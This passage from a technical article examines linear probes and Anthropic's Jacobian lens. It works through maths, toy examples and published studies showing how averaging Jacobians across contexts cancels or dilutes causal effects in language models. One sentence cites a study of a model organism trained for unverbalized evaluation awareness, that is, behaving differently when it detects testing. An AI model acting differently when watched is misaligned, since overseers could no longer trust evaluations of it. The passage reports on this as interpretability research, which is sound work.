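# Context-conditioned linear probes for causal structure in language model activations

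## Linear probes, causal effects and the Jacobian lens

A linear probe converts the numbers that a neural network computes partway through processing a text into something a person can read, such as a yes-or-no property of the text or a ranked list of words. It does this with a single linear map, which multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. A pooled probe uses the same map for every text. A context-conditioned probe uses a map that varies with the context, which is either the text before a given word or a class of such texts that share a topic, a task or an instruction.

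The choice between the two matters most when a probe is supposed to measure cause and effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a pooled probe that estimates how a language model's internal state affects the words it goes on to produce. Anthropic published the paper on its own research site, and its companion post, *A global workspace in language models*, is dated 6 July 2026. The J-lens averages across a thousand texts, so it can hide effects that occur only in some of them. It is not yet known how much it hides, or whether a probe with a narrower scope recovers real effects or merely fits noise. Much of the work on both questions, including the original paper, is a few months old and has not been peer reviewed, although Anthropic did ask for at least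 one public review of the paper.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. Between input and output, the model applies successive stages of computation, called layers, at every token position. An activation is the vector (ordered list) of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

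Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds a prediction of the next token, which the model extracts by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. In between, it holds intermediate results that can't readily be translated into words. Layers also move information between positions, but only forwards, so an activation can affect the output only at its own position and later ones.

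A direction is a vector in activation space that is taken to represent a concept or an effect. Many researchers expect concepts to correspond to directions, so that an activation contains more of a concept the further it extends along that concept's direction. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". When the model reaches "Jordan", it looks up several facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", well before it needs any of them to predict the next word. Many later computations may use "basketball", and use it in the same way for other players, so it would be efficient for the model to store the concept along one consistent direction in each layer. This argument suggests that training is likely to favour such directions, but it doesn't prove that models learn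 them.

### Reading information and measuring effects

In most of the literature, a "probe" is a map that researchers fit to labelled examples. They collect texts, label each one for some property, record the activations at one layer, and find the weights that best predict the label from those activations. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether a layer's activations contained information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. The studies found many kinds of information in activations, but Barez and colleagues caution that researchers need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from the presence of information in a network.

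Researchers cannot conclude from a probe's accuracy that the network uses the information. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *a* and *b*. Both rise whenever the text is in French, but the later layers use only *b* to compute the next word. A probe fitted to the labels "French" and "not French" could put all its weight on *a* and classify every text correctly, even though changing *a* while the model was running would not change the output. The fit depends on which numbers are correlated in the data, and *a* and *b* always rise together, so more data of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

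Something similar occurs in real models. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for a range of concepts into two parts and found that altering the part with about 93% of the variance had little effect on which concept the model named. Most of what a fitted probe could have picked up therefore had little influence on the model's answer.

The other kind of linear probe needs no labels. Researchers compute it from the model's derivatives, which give the rate at which a later number changes when an earlier one changes by a tiny amount and everything else in the input stays the same. In the French example, the derivative of the output is zero with respect to *a* but not with respect to *b*, which removes the confusion. Researchers can also check a derivative by changing the activation and measuring the effect. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes such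 a check on GPT-2, a small older model. The effects of small perturbations matched the computed derivatives to within one part in a million. This confirms the arithmetic for that model, but it doesn't show what happens under larger changes or in a different text.

### The Jacobian

With several inputs and several outputs there is a derivative for each combination, and the Jacobian is the matrix that collects them. Take the function

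$$f(a,b) = (ab,\; a+b).$$

At the input (2, 3) the output is (6, 5). Raise *a* by 0.01 and the output becomes (6.03, 5.01), so the first output moves three times as far as *a* did and the second moves equally far. Raise *b* by 0.01 instead and the output becomes (6.02, 5.01). With a row for each output and a column for each input, the Jacobian at this point is

$$J(2,3) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

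Multiplying this matrix by any small change in the input closely approximates the resulting change in the output. The approximation gets worse as the change gets bigger. For example, if we add 1 to both inputs, the approximation takes the first output from 6 to 11, but the actual value is 12. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical study of the J-lens, that the usable radius of the approximation shrinks where the function curves strongly.

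The matrix also applies to one input only. At (2, −3) the top left entry is −3 instead of 3, so raising *a* now lowers the first output. Only *b* differs between the two inputs, so it acts here as a kind of context for *a*.

In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at some layer and position, and the outputs are those at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. In one large open model, the stream is 6,144 numbers wide, so the Jacobian is a 6,144 × 6,144 matrix with nearly 38 million entries. There is a separate matrix for every text, layer and pair of positions. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the derivatives for a single text directly to measure how much each input token influences the model's prediction. The J-lens instead compresses many Jacobians into one matrix per layer.

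### From Jacobian to lens

The construction begins with one text, which the model processes in the ordinary way. Pick a layer $\ell$ and a token position *t*, and write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation there. For each position *t′* at or after *t*, the Jacobian describes how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would shift the final-layer vector $h_{\text{final},t'}$. Gurnee and colleagues then average these matrices over the starting position *t*, over the later positions *t′*, and over a collection of texts:

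$$J_\ell \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Multiplying an activation from layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ carries it into the coordinates of the final layer, where the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ can convert it to word scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) \;=\; \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

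Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding, and "softmax" converts scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting these numbers gives a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts. The list can include words that don't appear in the text. In an example from the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's companion code, the input is a face drawn in keyboard characters, with a caret for the nose. At the caret, the readout in the middle layers is "nose".

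The same formula gives a direction for every vocabulary token. This direction is the token's row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$, called its J-lens vector at layer $\ell$. The dot product of the vector with an activation gives the token's score, apart from the rescaling. A researcher interested in one token can therefore track its score without ranking the whole vocabulary. They can also add the vector to an activation, remove it, or replace it with another token's vector to swap one concept for another.

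There is a logical gap between the two formulas. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole activation, as if the activation were a small change from zero. In the two-number example, the equivalent step multiplies $J(2,3)$ by (2, 3) and gives 12 for the first output, when the true value is 6. The readout is therefore best read as a ranking of the words that an activation pushes towards, not as a forecast of the output, which it predicts badly, as the comparison with other lenses will show.

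### Fitting the lens

Anthropic's standard lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text similar to the data used in pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict general text. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes a model's updates during training, also computes the derivatives. Each backward pass starts from one number in the final-layer vector and computes that number's derivatives with respect to the activations at every layer, which gives one row of each layer's Jacobian. A full matrix therefore needs as many backward passes per text as there are numbers in the residual stream vector, though a computer can run many of them in a batch.

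Fitting a lens to a big model takes a lot of compute. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers a model with a residual stream 6,144 numbers wide. Fitting it took 96 batched backward passes per text, or about 526 seconds per text on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and its makers stopped at 250 texts. A lens has to be fitted only once per model, and each readout then takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the unembedding. For some models, people can skip the fitting by downloading ready-made lenses from collections such as *Jacobian Lens*, also on Hugging Face.

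Fewer texts are enough for many purposes. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens built from as few as 10 texts already beat the two older lenses they compared it with, and more data brought modest gains. The documentation of *jacobian-lens* describes about 100 texts as usable. The tests checked whether a lens lists certain expected words near the top and whether deleting a word's direction changes the output. A lens could pass both and still miss effects that hold only in legal contracts or only after a particular instruction, so its success with ten texts instead of a thousand does not show that Jacobians hardly differ between contexts.

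The published pseudocode differs from the formula in one detail. It sums the Jacobians over all positions at or after *t*, whereas the formula averages over the later positions *t′*. The pseudocode then averages the sums over the starting positions *t*, and finally over texts. Summing is convenient because a single backward pass can start from all positions at once and return the total.

This gives every pair of positions the same weight. A text of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs in which *t′* is at or after *t*, and the code returns 64.5 times the plain average over those pairs. The rescaling step before the unembedding removes this factor, but the equal weighting still favours early positions. A token near the start of a text has many positions after it and a token near the end has few, so the first 64 starting positions account for about three quarters of all pairs. They would account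 for half if the code averaged over *t′* separately for each *t*. The fit therefore gives more weight to activations with little text before them, and no activation in it has more than 127 tokens of context. As a result, the standard lens does not measure effects that activations have only after a long conversation or a page of instructions.

Larger Jacobians also influence the average more, even though all are weighted equally. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total size. Some were pairs of neighbouring positions, where an activation mainly prepares the next token. Others involved a few special positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. A lens built from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians recovered the expected words better than the standard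 lens did. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress, but if the result holds up, the plain average is not even the best pooled summary.

Gurnee and colleagues tried variations of the lens. For most of their results, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used a lens that stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. They also compared means with medians, held attention patterns fixed, and separated effects on the present token from effects on later ones. Results were fairly consistent across these choices. Restricting the collection of texts brought no meaningful improvement, but the examples they give concern which positions to leave out (the first few tokens, or tokens that precede punctuation). This is therefore little evidence about context-conditioned probes, such as a lens for a single topic or task.

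### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older tools also convert intermediate activations into words, and they differ from the J-lens only in the map they apply before the unembedding. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate activation, which is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. This works if a direction means the same thing at layer $\ell$ as at the final layer. That is roughly true in the last layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and the logit lens and the J-lens agree closely there. In earlier layers the assumption fails, and the logit lens returns fragments.

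The tuned lens has a linear map plus a constant term for each layer, trained so that the resulting word scores match the model's final prediction. It is a fitted probe whose label is the model's own output, and like other fitted probes it can use anything in the activations that correlates with its label. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a question that the model answers in two steps, first identifying the planet Mars and then its colour, red. Through the layers, the J-lens readouts go from "color" to "Mars" to "red", while the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. Training favours skipping the intermediate step because early correlates of the eventual answer already help the tuned lens match it. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens barely depends on the activation. Its linear part is close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens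 in predicting the output comes from the constant term.

On all six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens ranked that concept higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and substantial on other sets, such as multilingual prompts and arithmetic with an order of operations. On the multi-step questions, deleting J-lens directions from the activations also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the other lenses' directions. The tuned lens was best at predicting the next token, and the J-lens was worst. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor next-token prediction as a virtue, and it is at least consistent with the tool's purpose. However, Anthropic was testing its own method, and the prompts all concern concepts that fit into a single word.

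The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the rest of the model with a linear approximation, but they differ greatly. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* attributes this to how the approximations are made. The tuned lens uses regression, which captures what tends to be true at the final layer when a concept is present earlier, including everything the model goes on to work out from it. The J-lens uses the derivative, which captures the effect of slightly increasing the concept and leaves out that further processing.

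There is a special case in which the two coincide. Yan and colleagues use a classical result, Stein's lemma, to show that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the output is a smooth function *f* of the activation *h*, then the average Jacobian equals the slope that least-squares regression would find:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

On this reading the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of later activations. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer activations are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Another limitation seems at least as serious. The theorem treats the output as a function of one activation, but in a transformer the output also depends on activations at other positions, which correlate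 with the first because they come from the same text. Regression then attributes the effects of neighbouring activations to that one activation, as the probe in the French example attributed the effect of *b* to *a*. This happens whether or not the distribution is Gaussian.

### Why the J-lens averages

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over texts to isolate the model's general disposition to put a concept into words. According to them, the Jacobian for a single text mixes this disposition with the particular use of the concept in that text.

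Suppose the activation at some position in a text contains the direction for "hot". If the text asks for opposites, a slight increase along that direction makes the word "cold" more likely. If it asks for a French translation, the same increase favours "chaud", and in a weather report it favours "hot" itself, or "summer". Averaged over enough texts, these context-specific effects should fade because they favour different words, while the tendency to say "hot" when the occasion arises remains. If the aim is to label the direction with a word, the right label is therefore "hot" rather than "cold".

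The design makes sense for that aim, and the J-lens readouts suggest that it often succeeds. But the direction's effect on "cold" in the text about opposites was real, and someone trying to explain or predict the model's behaviour in that text would need to know about it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises a related worry about narrowly used concepts. If only one part of the model ever produces a concept and only one other part reads it, those parts don't need the shared direction and may use a different one. The same review calls the averaged Jacobian a crude approach that will yield noisy directions even for the concepts it does capture.

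The two-number function shows how complete the loss can be. Its Jacobians at (2, 3) and (2, −3) average to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} -3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At both inputs, *a* has a stronger effect on the first output than *b* does, but averaging over the inputs cancels the effect of *a* and leaves the effect of *b* intact. Which effects does the average lose in a language model, which has thousands of numbers instead of two and an enormous variety of contexts instead of a change of sign?

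## Theory: what an average over contexts cancels or dilutes

For any one direction, the loss from averaging over contexts has an exact formula. Let $v$ be a unit direction at a given layer. For each context $c$, let $G_c$ be the Jacobian from that layer's activation at one token position to the final layer, averaged over the later positions. A small step along $v$ changes the final layer by $G_c v$ times the size of the step, so $G_c v$ is the direction's effect in that context. The pooled map is the average over contexts, $J = \mathbb{E}_c[G_c]$.

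Each effect equals the average effect plus a deviation, $G_c v = Jv + d_c$. Its squared length is $\|Jv\|^2 + 2\,Jv\cdot d_c + \|d_c\|^2$. The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over contexts, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|^2 \;=\; \|Jv\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v - Jv\|^2.$$

The left side is the mean squared effect of $v$. The pooled map keeps only the first term on the right. The second term is the mean squared deviation from the average effect, and it is the smallest mean squared error that any single matrix can achieve for $v$, because replacing $J$ with another matrix $M$ would increase the error by $\|(J-M)v\|^2$.

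### Cancellation and dilution

Suppose a value computed later in the model is $y = xc$, where $x$ is part of the activation and $c$ is +1 or −1 equally often, depending on something else in the text. For example, $x$ might record whether a review praises a film, and $c$ whether the instruction asks for the reviewer's opinion or its opposite. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $c$, so the effect has size 1 in every text. But the derivatives average to 0, so the pooled map misses the effect entirely. Adding more texts only brings the estimate closer to 0. This case is plausible, since some concept directions do reverse during a conversation.

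If one sign is more common than the other, part of the effect remains after averaging. If $c$ is +1 in 75% of contexts and −1 in the rest, the average derivative is 0.5, and the pooled map keeps a quarter of the mean squared effect.

The instruction's effect can also average to zero. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $c$ is $x$, which averages to zero if reviews are favourable as often as they are unfavourable. With a pooled probe at this layer, neither number would therefore appear to matter, although together they determine $y$ completely. By a later layer, the model may have computed their product and stored it in the residual stream as a separate number, $p = xc$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $p$ is 1 in every context, so averaging does not cancel it. A researcher who applies a pooled probe to every layer may thus find the product but not the two numbers that went into it.

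Averaging can dilute an effect even if its sign never changes. Suppose one direction has an effect of 5 in 1% of contexts and none in the rest, while another has an effect of 0.2 everywhere. The first averages 0.05, so the pooled map ranks it below the second. Ranking by mean squared effect would reverse the order, with 0.25 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The pooled map keeps only 1% of the first direction's mean squared effect.

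Small samples make this worse. If the 1% consists of one type of text, a lens built from 1,000 texts will include about ten of that type, but a lens built from 100 texts has a 37% chance of including none, in which case its estimate of the effect is exactly zero.

How much an average dilutes an effect depends on how often the effect holds, not on how often the concept appears. Few texts mention basketball, but if a step along the "basketball" direction would favour the same words in any text, the average keeps the effect at full strength. This is because a derivative measures what a change would do, whether or not the concept is present. Averaging can dilute effects that depend on something else in the context, such as an instruction that makes the model use the concept in an unusual way.

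Yan and colleagues' filter, which keeps only the largest Jacobians, addresses a similar dilution across token positions instead of texts, but its benefit depends on the cutoff. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected concept appeared among the top ten words. Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average count over six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. The filter didn't help at all on multi-step factual questions. Filtering by size also wouldn't prevent cancellation, since effects of +1 and −1 are equally large and both would pass.

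### Response magnitude and coherence

The theory paper by Ostrow and colleagues, a preprint from October 2026, splits the strength of a pooled effect into three factors. Write $K_{c,\tau}$ for the Jacobian from a position in context $c$ to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later. Averaging over the lags $\tau$ gives $G_c$. (Their version starts at the next token, whereas Anthropic's formula also includes the current one.) For a direction $v$ of length one, they define

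$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|Jv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}.$$

The first is the response magnitude, the average size of the effect over all contexts and lags. The second, lag coherence, is 1 if a step along $v$ has the same effect at every later position, and it falls towards 0 if the effect keeps changing direction from one token to the next. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is the same measure taken across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that it would fall, for example, if the rule "today is opposite day" were added to a text, because the model would have to process every concept differently.

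When we multiply the three factors, the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The direction that the pooled map amplifies most is therefore the one with the largest product, followed by the one with the largest product among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Each word's J-lens vector is a mixture of these directions, weighted by how strongly the map amplifies each one and by how well the map's output for it lines up with the word's row in the unembedding. A direction whose effects cancel between contexts has a product near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to any word's vector.

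Context coherence detects cancellation but not dilution. It is the size of the average effect divided by the average size of the effect. In the dilution example both are 0.05, so coherence is 1. Nothing cancels because the effect, though absent from most contexts, has the same direction wherever it occurs. For the examples above, the table compares context coherence with the share of the mean squared effect that remains after averaging.

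| Effect of the direction | Average effect | Average size of effect | Context coherence | Mean squared effect | Share the pooled map keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in every context | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 100% |
| +1 or −1 equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 in 1% of contexts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 1% |

A context coherence of 1 does not show that the direction works the same way in every context. The share in the last column is the better test because it is low under both cancellation and dilution.

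This also matters for finding the effects that a pooled map has lost. Ostrow and colleagues suggest looking for directions with minimal context coherence. Such a search would miss diluted effects, and it could return directions that hardly affect anything. It would be more useful to look for a large mean squared deviation, which equals

$$v^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_c[G_c^\top G_c] - J^\top J\big)v.$$

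The directions that maximise it are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix in brackets, and they can be computed from the same Jacobians as the lens. With few texts, though, one unusual text could dominate the result.

Averaging can also weaken effects that do not oppose each other. For example, the "hot" direction makes "cold" more likely in a text about opposites and "chaud" more likely in a translation. If the same step has equally large effects on the final layer in $n$ equally common contexts, and these effects are all at right angles to each other, their average is only $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as each effect, or a tenth as long with 100 contexts. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version for Jacobians that consist of a shared part and a context-specific part. The less the context-specific effects overlap, the more the shared part dominates the average, which is what Anthropic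 wanted from averaging. However, the proof assumes that the context-specific part is no larger than the shared part before averaging, and whether that is true in a language model has to be tested.

### Explained variance

Ostrow and colleagues prove that the share of the variance in activations explained by a pooled lens's directions can't be used to judge how much the lens misses. The directions that averaging selects may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

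Their proof uses an activation with two numbers. A step along the first has an effect of size $s$ in every context and at every lag. A step along the second has an effect of the same size, but its sign depends on the context and alternates from one lag to the next. The second direction's effects cancel in the average, which leaves only the first direction. If the first number has variance $\beta$ across texts and the second has variance 1, this direction explains a fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the total variance, which approaches 0 as $\beta$ shrinks. Swapping the two variances makes the fraction approach 1 instead. Changing the variances doesn't change the Jacobians, so the lens stays the same.

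Ostrow and colleagues use the result to explain why J-lens directions in Anthropic's experiments never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. A small share doesn't mean the lens is defective, but it isn't reassuring either. In the proof, the direction the lens loses is as powerful in any given context as the one it keeps, and the lost direction can carry nearly all the variance.

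### Tests on toy models and four language models

To check the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which hidden states change at random and some tokens reveal them. The experiment on context coherence uses three hidden states, each with two possible values. A key in the preceding token specifies whether the revealed value is true or inverted. Each state has its own key, which inverts the value with probability $(1-\psi)/2$. At $\psi = 0$ this is the cancellation example again, since the same token is evidence for each value half the time.

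In theory, for a predictor that makes the best possible use of the evidence, the context coherence of each state should equal its $\psi$. The three states had $\psi$ set to 0, 0.75 and 1, and their coherences under the lens were in the predicted order for both the ideal predictor and the trained transformers. But the transformers' coherences were closer together than predicted, well above zero for the state with $\psi = 0$ and below the predicted values for the other two. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information independently of context. If larger models share this bias, averaging would lose less than the structure of a task implies. The suggestion is tentative, because they also found this lens noisier than those in their other experiments.

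They also studied real language models, though in less detail. They used four open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B) and 96 texts from 16 datasets. Six of the datasets were Wikipedia in different languages, and the rest included computer code, mathematics, news, poems, contracts and recipes. At eight positions in each text, they computed the Jacobian from the middle of the model to its last layer, one token ahead, which gave 768 matrices per model. They then compared each matrix with the average of all 768, using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies its most important directions. In two-dimensional plots, the average stood apart from the individual matrices in all four models, and the directions it amplified also differed from theirs.

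This shows that the average Jacobian isn't a typical Jacobian. How much it loses is another matter. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix amplifies one direction three times as much as the other, but their average amplifies both by a factor of 2. The average has different singular values from either matrix, even though no effect has cancelled. They would change in the same way if the Jacobians varied with the topic, with the word at each position, or with nothing a researcher could identify.

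For a context-conditioned probe, these possibilities have very different consequences. Suppose we sort the contexts into groups, such as topics, where group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all contexts and has the average Jacobian $J_k$. The loss then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v - Jv\|^2 = \sum_k p_k\,\|J_k v - Jv\|^2 \;+\; \sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}_{c\in k}\|G_c v - J_k v\|^2.$$

A separate map for each group recovers the first sum, which measures differences between groups, but not the second. In the cancellation example, grouping the texts by instruction recovers everything, while grouping them by film genre recovers nothing because the two signs are equally common in every genre. Ostrow and colleagues had 48 matrices from each dataset for each model, enough for a first estimate of both sums. But they measured the coherences only in their toy models, and their plots do not separate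 variation between datasets from variation within them.

### The case for averaging

There is a purpose for which the averaged Jacobian is the right choice. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, consider steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to make some word more likely. Let $\delta$ be the added vector, $N$ the number of positions at which we add it, and $v_w$ the J-lens vector of the word $w$. If $\delta$ is small and we ignore changes in the final rescaling, then

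$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[\text{total change in the score of } w\big] \approx N\, v_w^\top \delta.$$

To first order, the change in each text is a linear function of $\delta$, so the average change is the same function with the average Jacobian in place of the text's own. This average is $v_w^\top\delta$, where $v_w$ is the J-lens vector, and among all vectors $\delta$ of a given length it is largest when $\delta$ points along $v_w$. The J-lens vector is therefore the best choice if we have to pick one vector without knowing the text, however much the Jacobians vary between texts.

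Murphy and Brostow also provide evidence that these vectors capture something general. They fitted a rotation between the J-lens vectors of two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Steering with a mapped vector changed the scores of about 2,500 non-target words similarly to steering with the receiving model's own vector. Averaged over 56 model pairings, the correlation between these changes was 0.78 in the middle of the models and 0.72 in late layers. It vanished when they shuffled the words before fitting. Such agreement between separately trained models would be hard to explain if averaging left mostly noise. However, the test only covers what survives the average, so an effect that cancels in both models would not lower the correlation.

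The guarantee also covers only the average result. If a vector raises a word's score by 1 in 60% of texts and lowers it by 1 in the other 40%, its average effect is still +0.2. Similar reversals occur with ordinary steering vectors, which researchers typically obtain by averaging the differences between activations on examples with and without some behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports vectors that increased the target behaviour on average but shifted between 29% and 43% of samples the other way. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. That resembles context coherence, although it measures agreement between activations rather than effects. Steering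 also takes large steps, so some of the reversals may come from curvature rather than context.

Whether the average is good enough depends on its use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) repeats Anthropic's reason for averaging, but tests whether J-lens readouts can predict a behaviour of one specially trained model. The contextual part that averaging removes could be the part that helps predict that behaviour.

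### Simpson's paradox

A related problem is Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose that *x* is 0, 1 and 2 in three formal texts, with *y* at 5, 6 and 7, and that *x* is 4, 5 and 6 in three informal texts, with *y* at 1, 2 and 3. Within each group, *y* rises by 1 each time *x* does. But the best-fitting line through all six points has a slope of −0.71, because the informal texts have higher values of *x* and lower values of *y* than the formal ones.

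A probe fitted to pooled data can make this mistake, but an average of derivatives can't. If raising *x* by 1 raises *y* by 1 in every text, the average derivative is 1, however else the groups differ. The J-lens can cancel or dilute an effect, but it can't reverse the sign of one that is positive in every context. The two kinds of probe agree when activations are Gaussian and determine the output by themselves. If contexts form separate clusters, the activations aren't Gaussian. Yan and colleagues derived the gap between the two probes for non-Gaussian activations. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was largest in early layers and shrank towards the final one.

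The paradox can still affect comparisons between two J-lenses. Suppose a direction has an effect of 3 in code and 1 in prose in one model, and 4 in code and 2 in prose in another. If the first model's lens is fitted on texts that are 90% code, and the second's on texts that are 90% prose, the average effects are 2.8 and 2.2. The effect then appears stronger in the first model, even though it is stronger in the second for both kinds of text. Lenses fitted on different collections of text are therefore not directly comparable.

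### Links that exist only in some contexts

A causal graph represents variables as points and draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It normally has one set of arrows for all the data. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, study systems in which some arrows exist only part of the time and nobody has recorded when. Their main application is climate data, where, for instance, cloud cover controls the sun's influence. Their method produces a single graph with every arrow that exists in any context, and labels the arrows that exist only in some contexts.

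The dilution example fits this scheme because its arrow is present in 1% of contexts. A pooled probe would show that arrow as very weak but always present. Cancellation fits less well, because the arrow from $x$ to $y$ is present in every context and only its sign changes, so a label for presence or absence would miss the change.

Two of Rabel and Runge's points apply to language models. The first is that the number of contexts can grow quickly with the number of arrows that switch on and off. If ten arrows switch independently, there are up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and a method that treats each combination as a separate context will have little data for any of them. Rabel and Runge therefore examine one arrow at a time. A probe for a single effect could likewise condition only on whatever switches that effect.

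Some methods first sort the data into contexts and then analyse each one. The sorting is never perfect, and with more data the analysis becomes sensitive enough to detect false relations created by sorting errors. Rabel and Runge found in simulations that such methods got substantially worse on large datasets. They recommend testing directly whether a dependence holds always, never or only sometimes, without first working out which data belong to which context. Even this requires assumptions about what contexts look like, since no method can detect every possible pattern from data alone. Researchers who study language models can compute the derivative in each text instead of inferring the causal arrow from correlations, but they still have to find out what makes the derivative vary.

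### Selection bias

Narrowing the data can also create an association between two features when a researcher selects texts by a variable that both features influence. Suppose that half of all requests to a model mention weapons and, independently, half are in French, and that the model refuses a request if either is true. A researcher studying refusals fits a probe for French only to requests that the model refused. Among these, every request that doesn't mention weapons is in French, but only half of those that do mention weapons are. The probe would therefore give negative weight to the weapons direction. In the full set of requests the two features are unrelated, so a pooled probe would give that direction no weight.

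The conditioned probe is more accurate than the pooled one on refused requests, and would be on new ones too, because the same selection produces the same association there. But removing the mention of weapons from an activation would not turn the request into French. An intervention can therefore reveal a mistake that accuracy on held-out data cannot.

The same bias can arise when researchers group texts by the model's output or by clusters of activations, because many features influence which group a text ends up in. It does not arise if they assign the context themselves, for example by adding a randomly chosen instruction to each text, because no feature of the text then influences the assignment. Averaged Jacobians are less exposed to this bias because, if changing one number has no effect on another in any text, the derivative is zero in every text and so is its average over any selection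 of texts. Selection can still exaggerate a real effect, for instance by picking out the texts in which it is strongest.

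## Observation: does a direction keep its meaning across contexts?

Researchers can look for context dependence in real models without computing derivatives. They fit a direction in one context, keep it fixed, and check whether its readings mean the same thing in other contexts. Most such studies examine truth, because it is easy to collect statements that are true or false regardless of the text before them. The 2026 studies discussed here are all preprints.

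Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that such readings can reverse completely. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and used yes-or-no questions with known answers, half of them "yes", such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question with both answers in turn and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fit a logistic regression, a standard linear probe for two-way labels, on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was factual, and tested it on the remaining 10%.

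To track the direction across contexts, they used a margin. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

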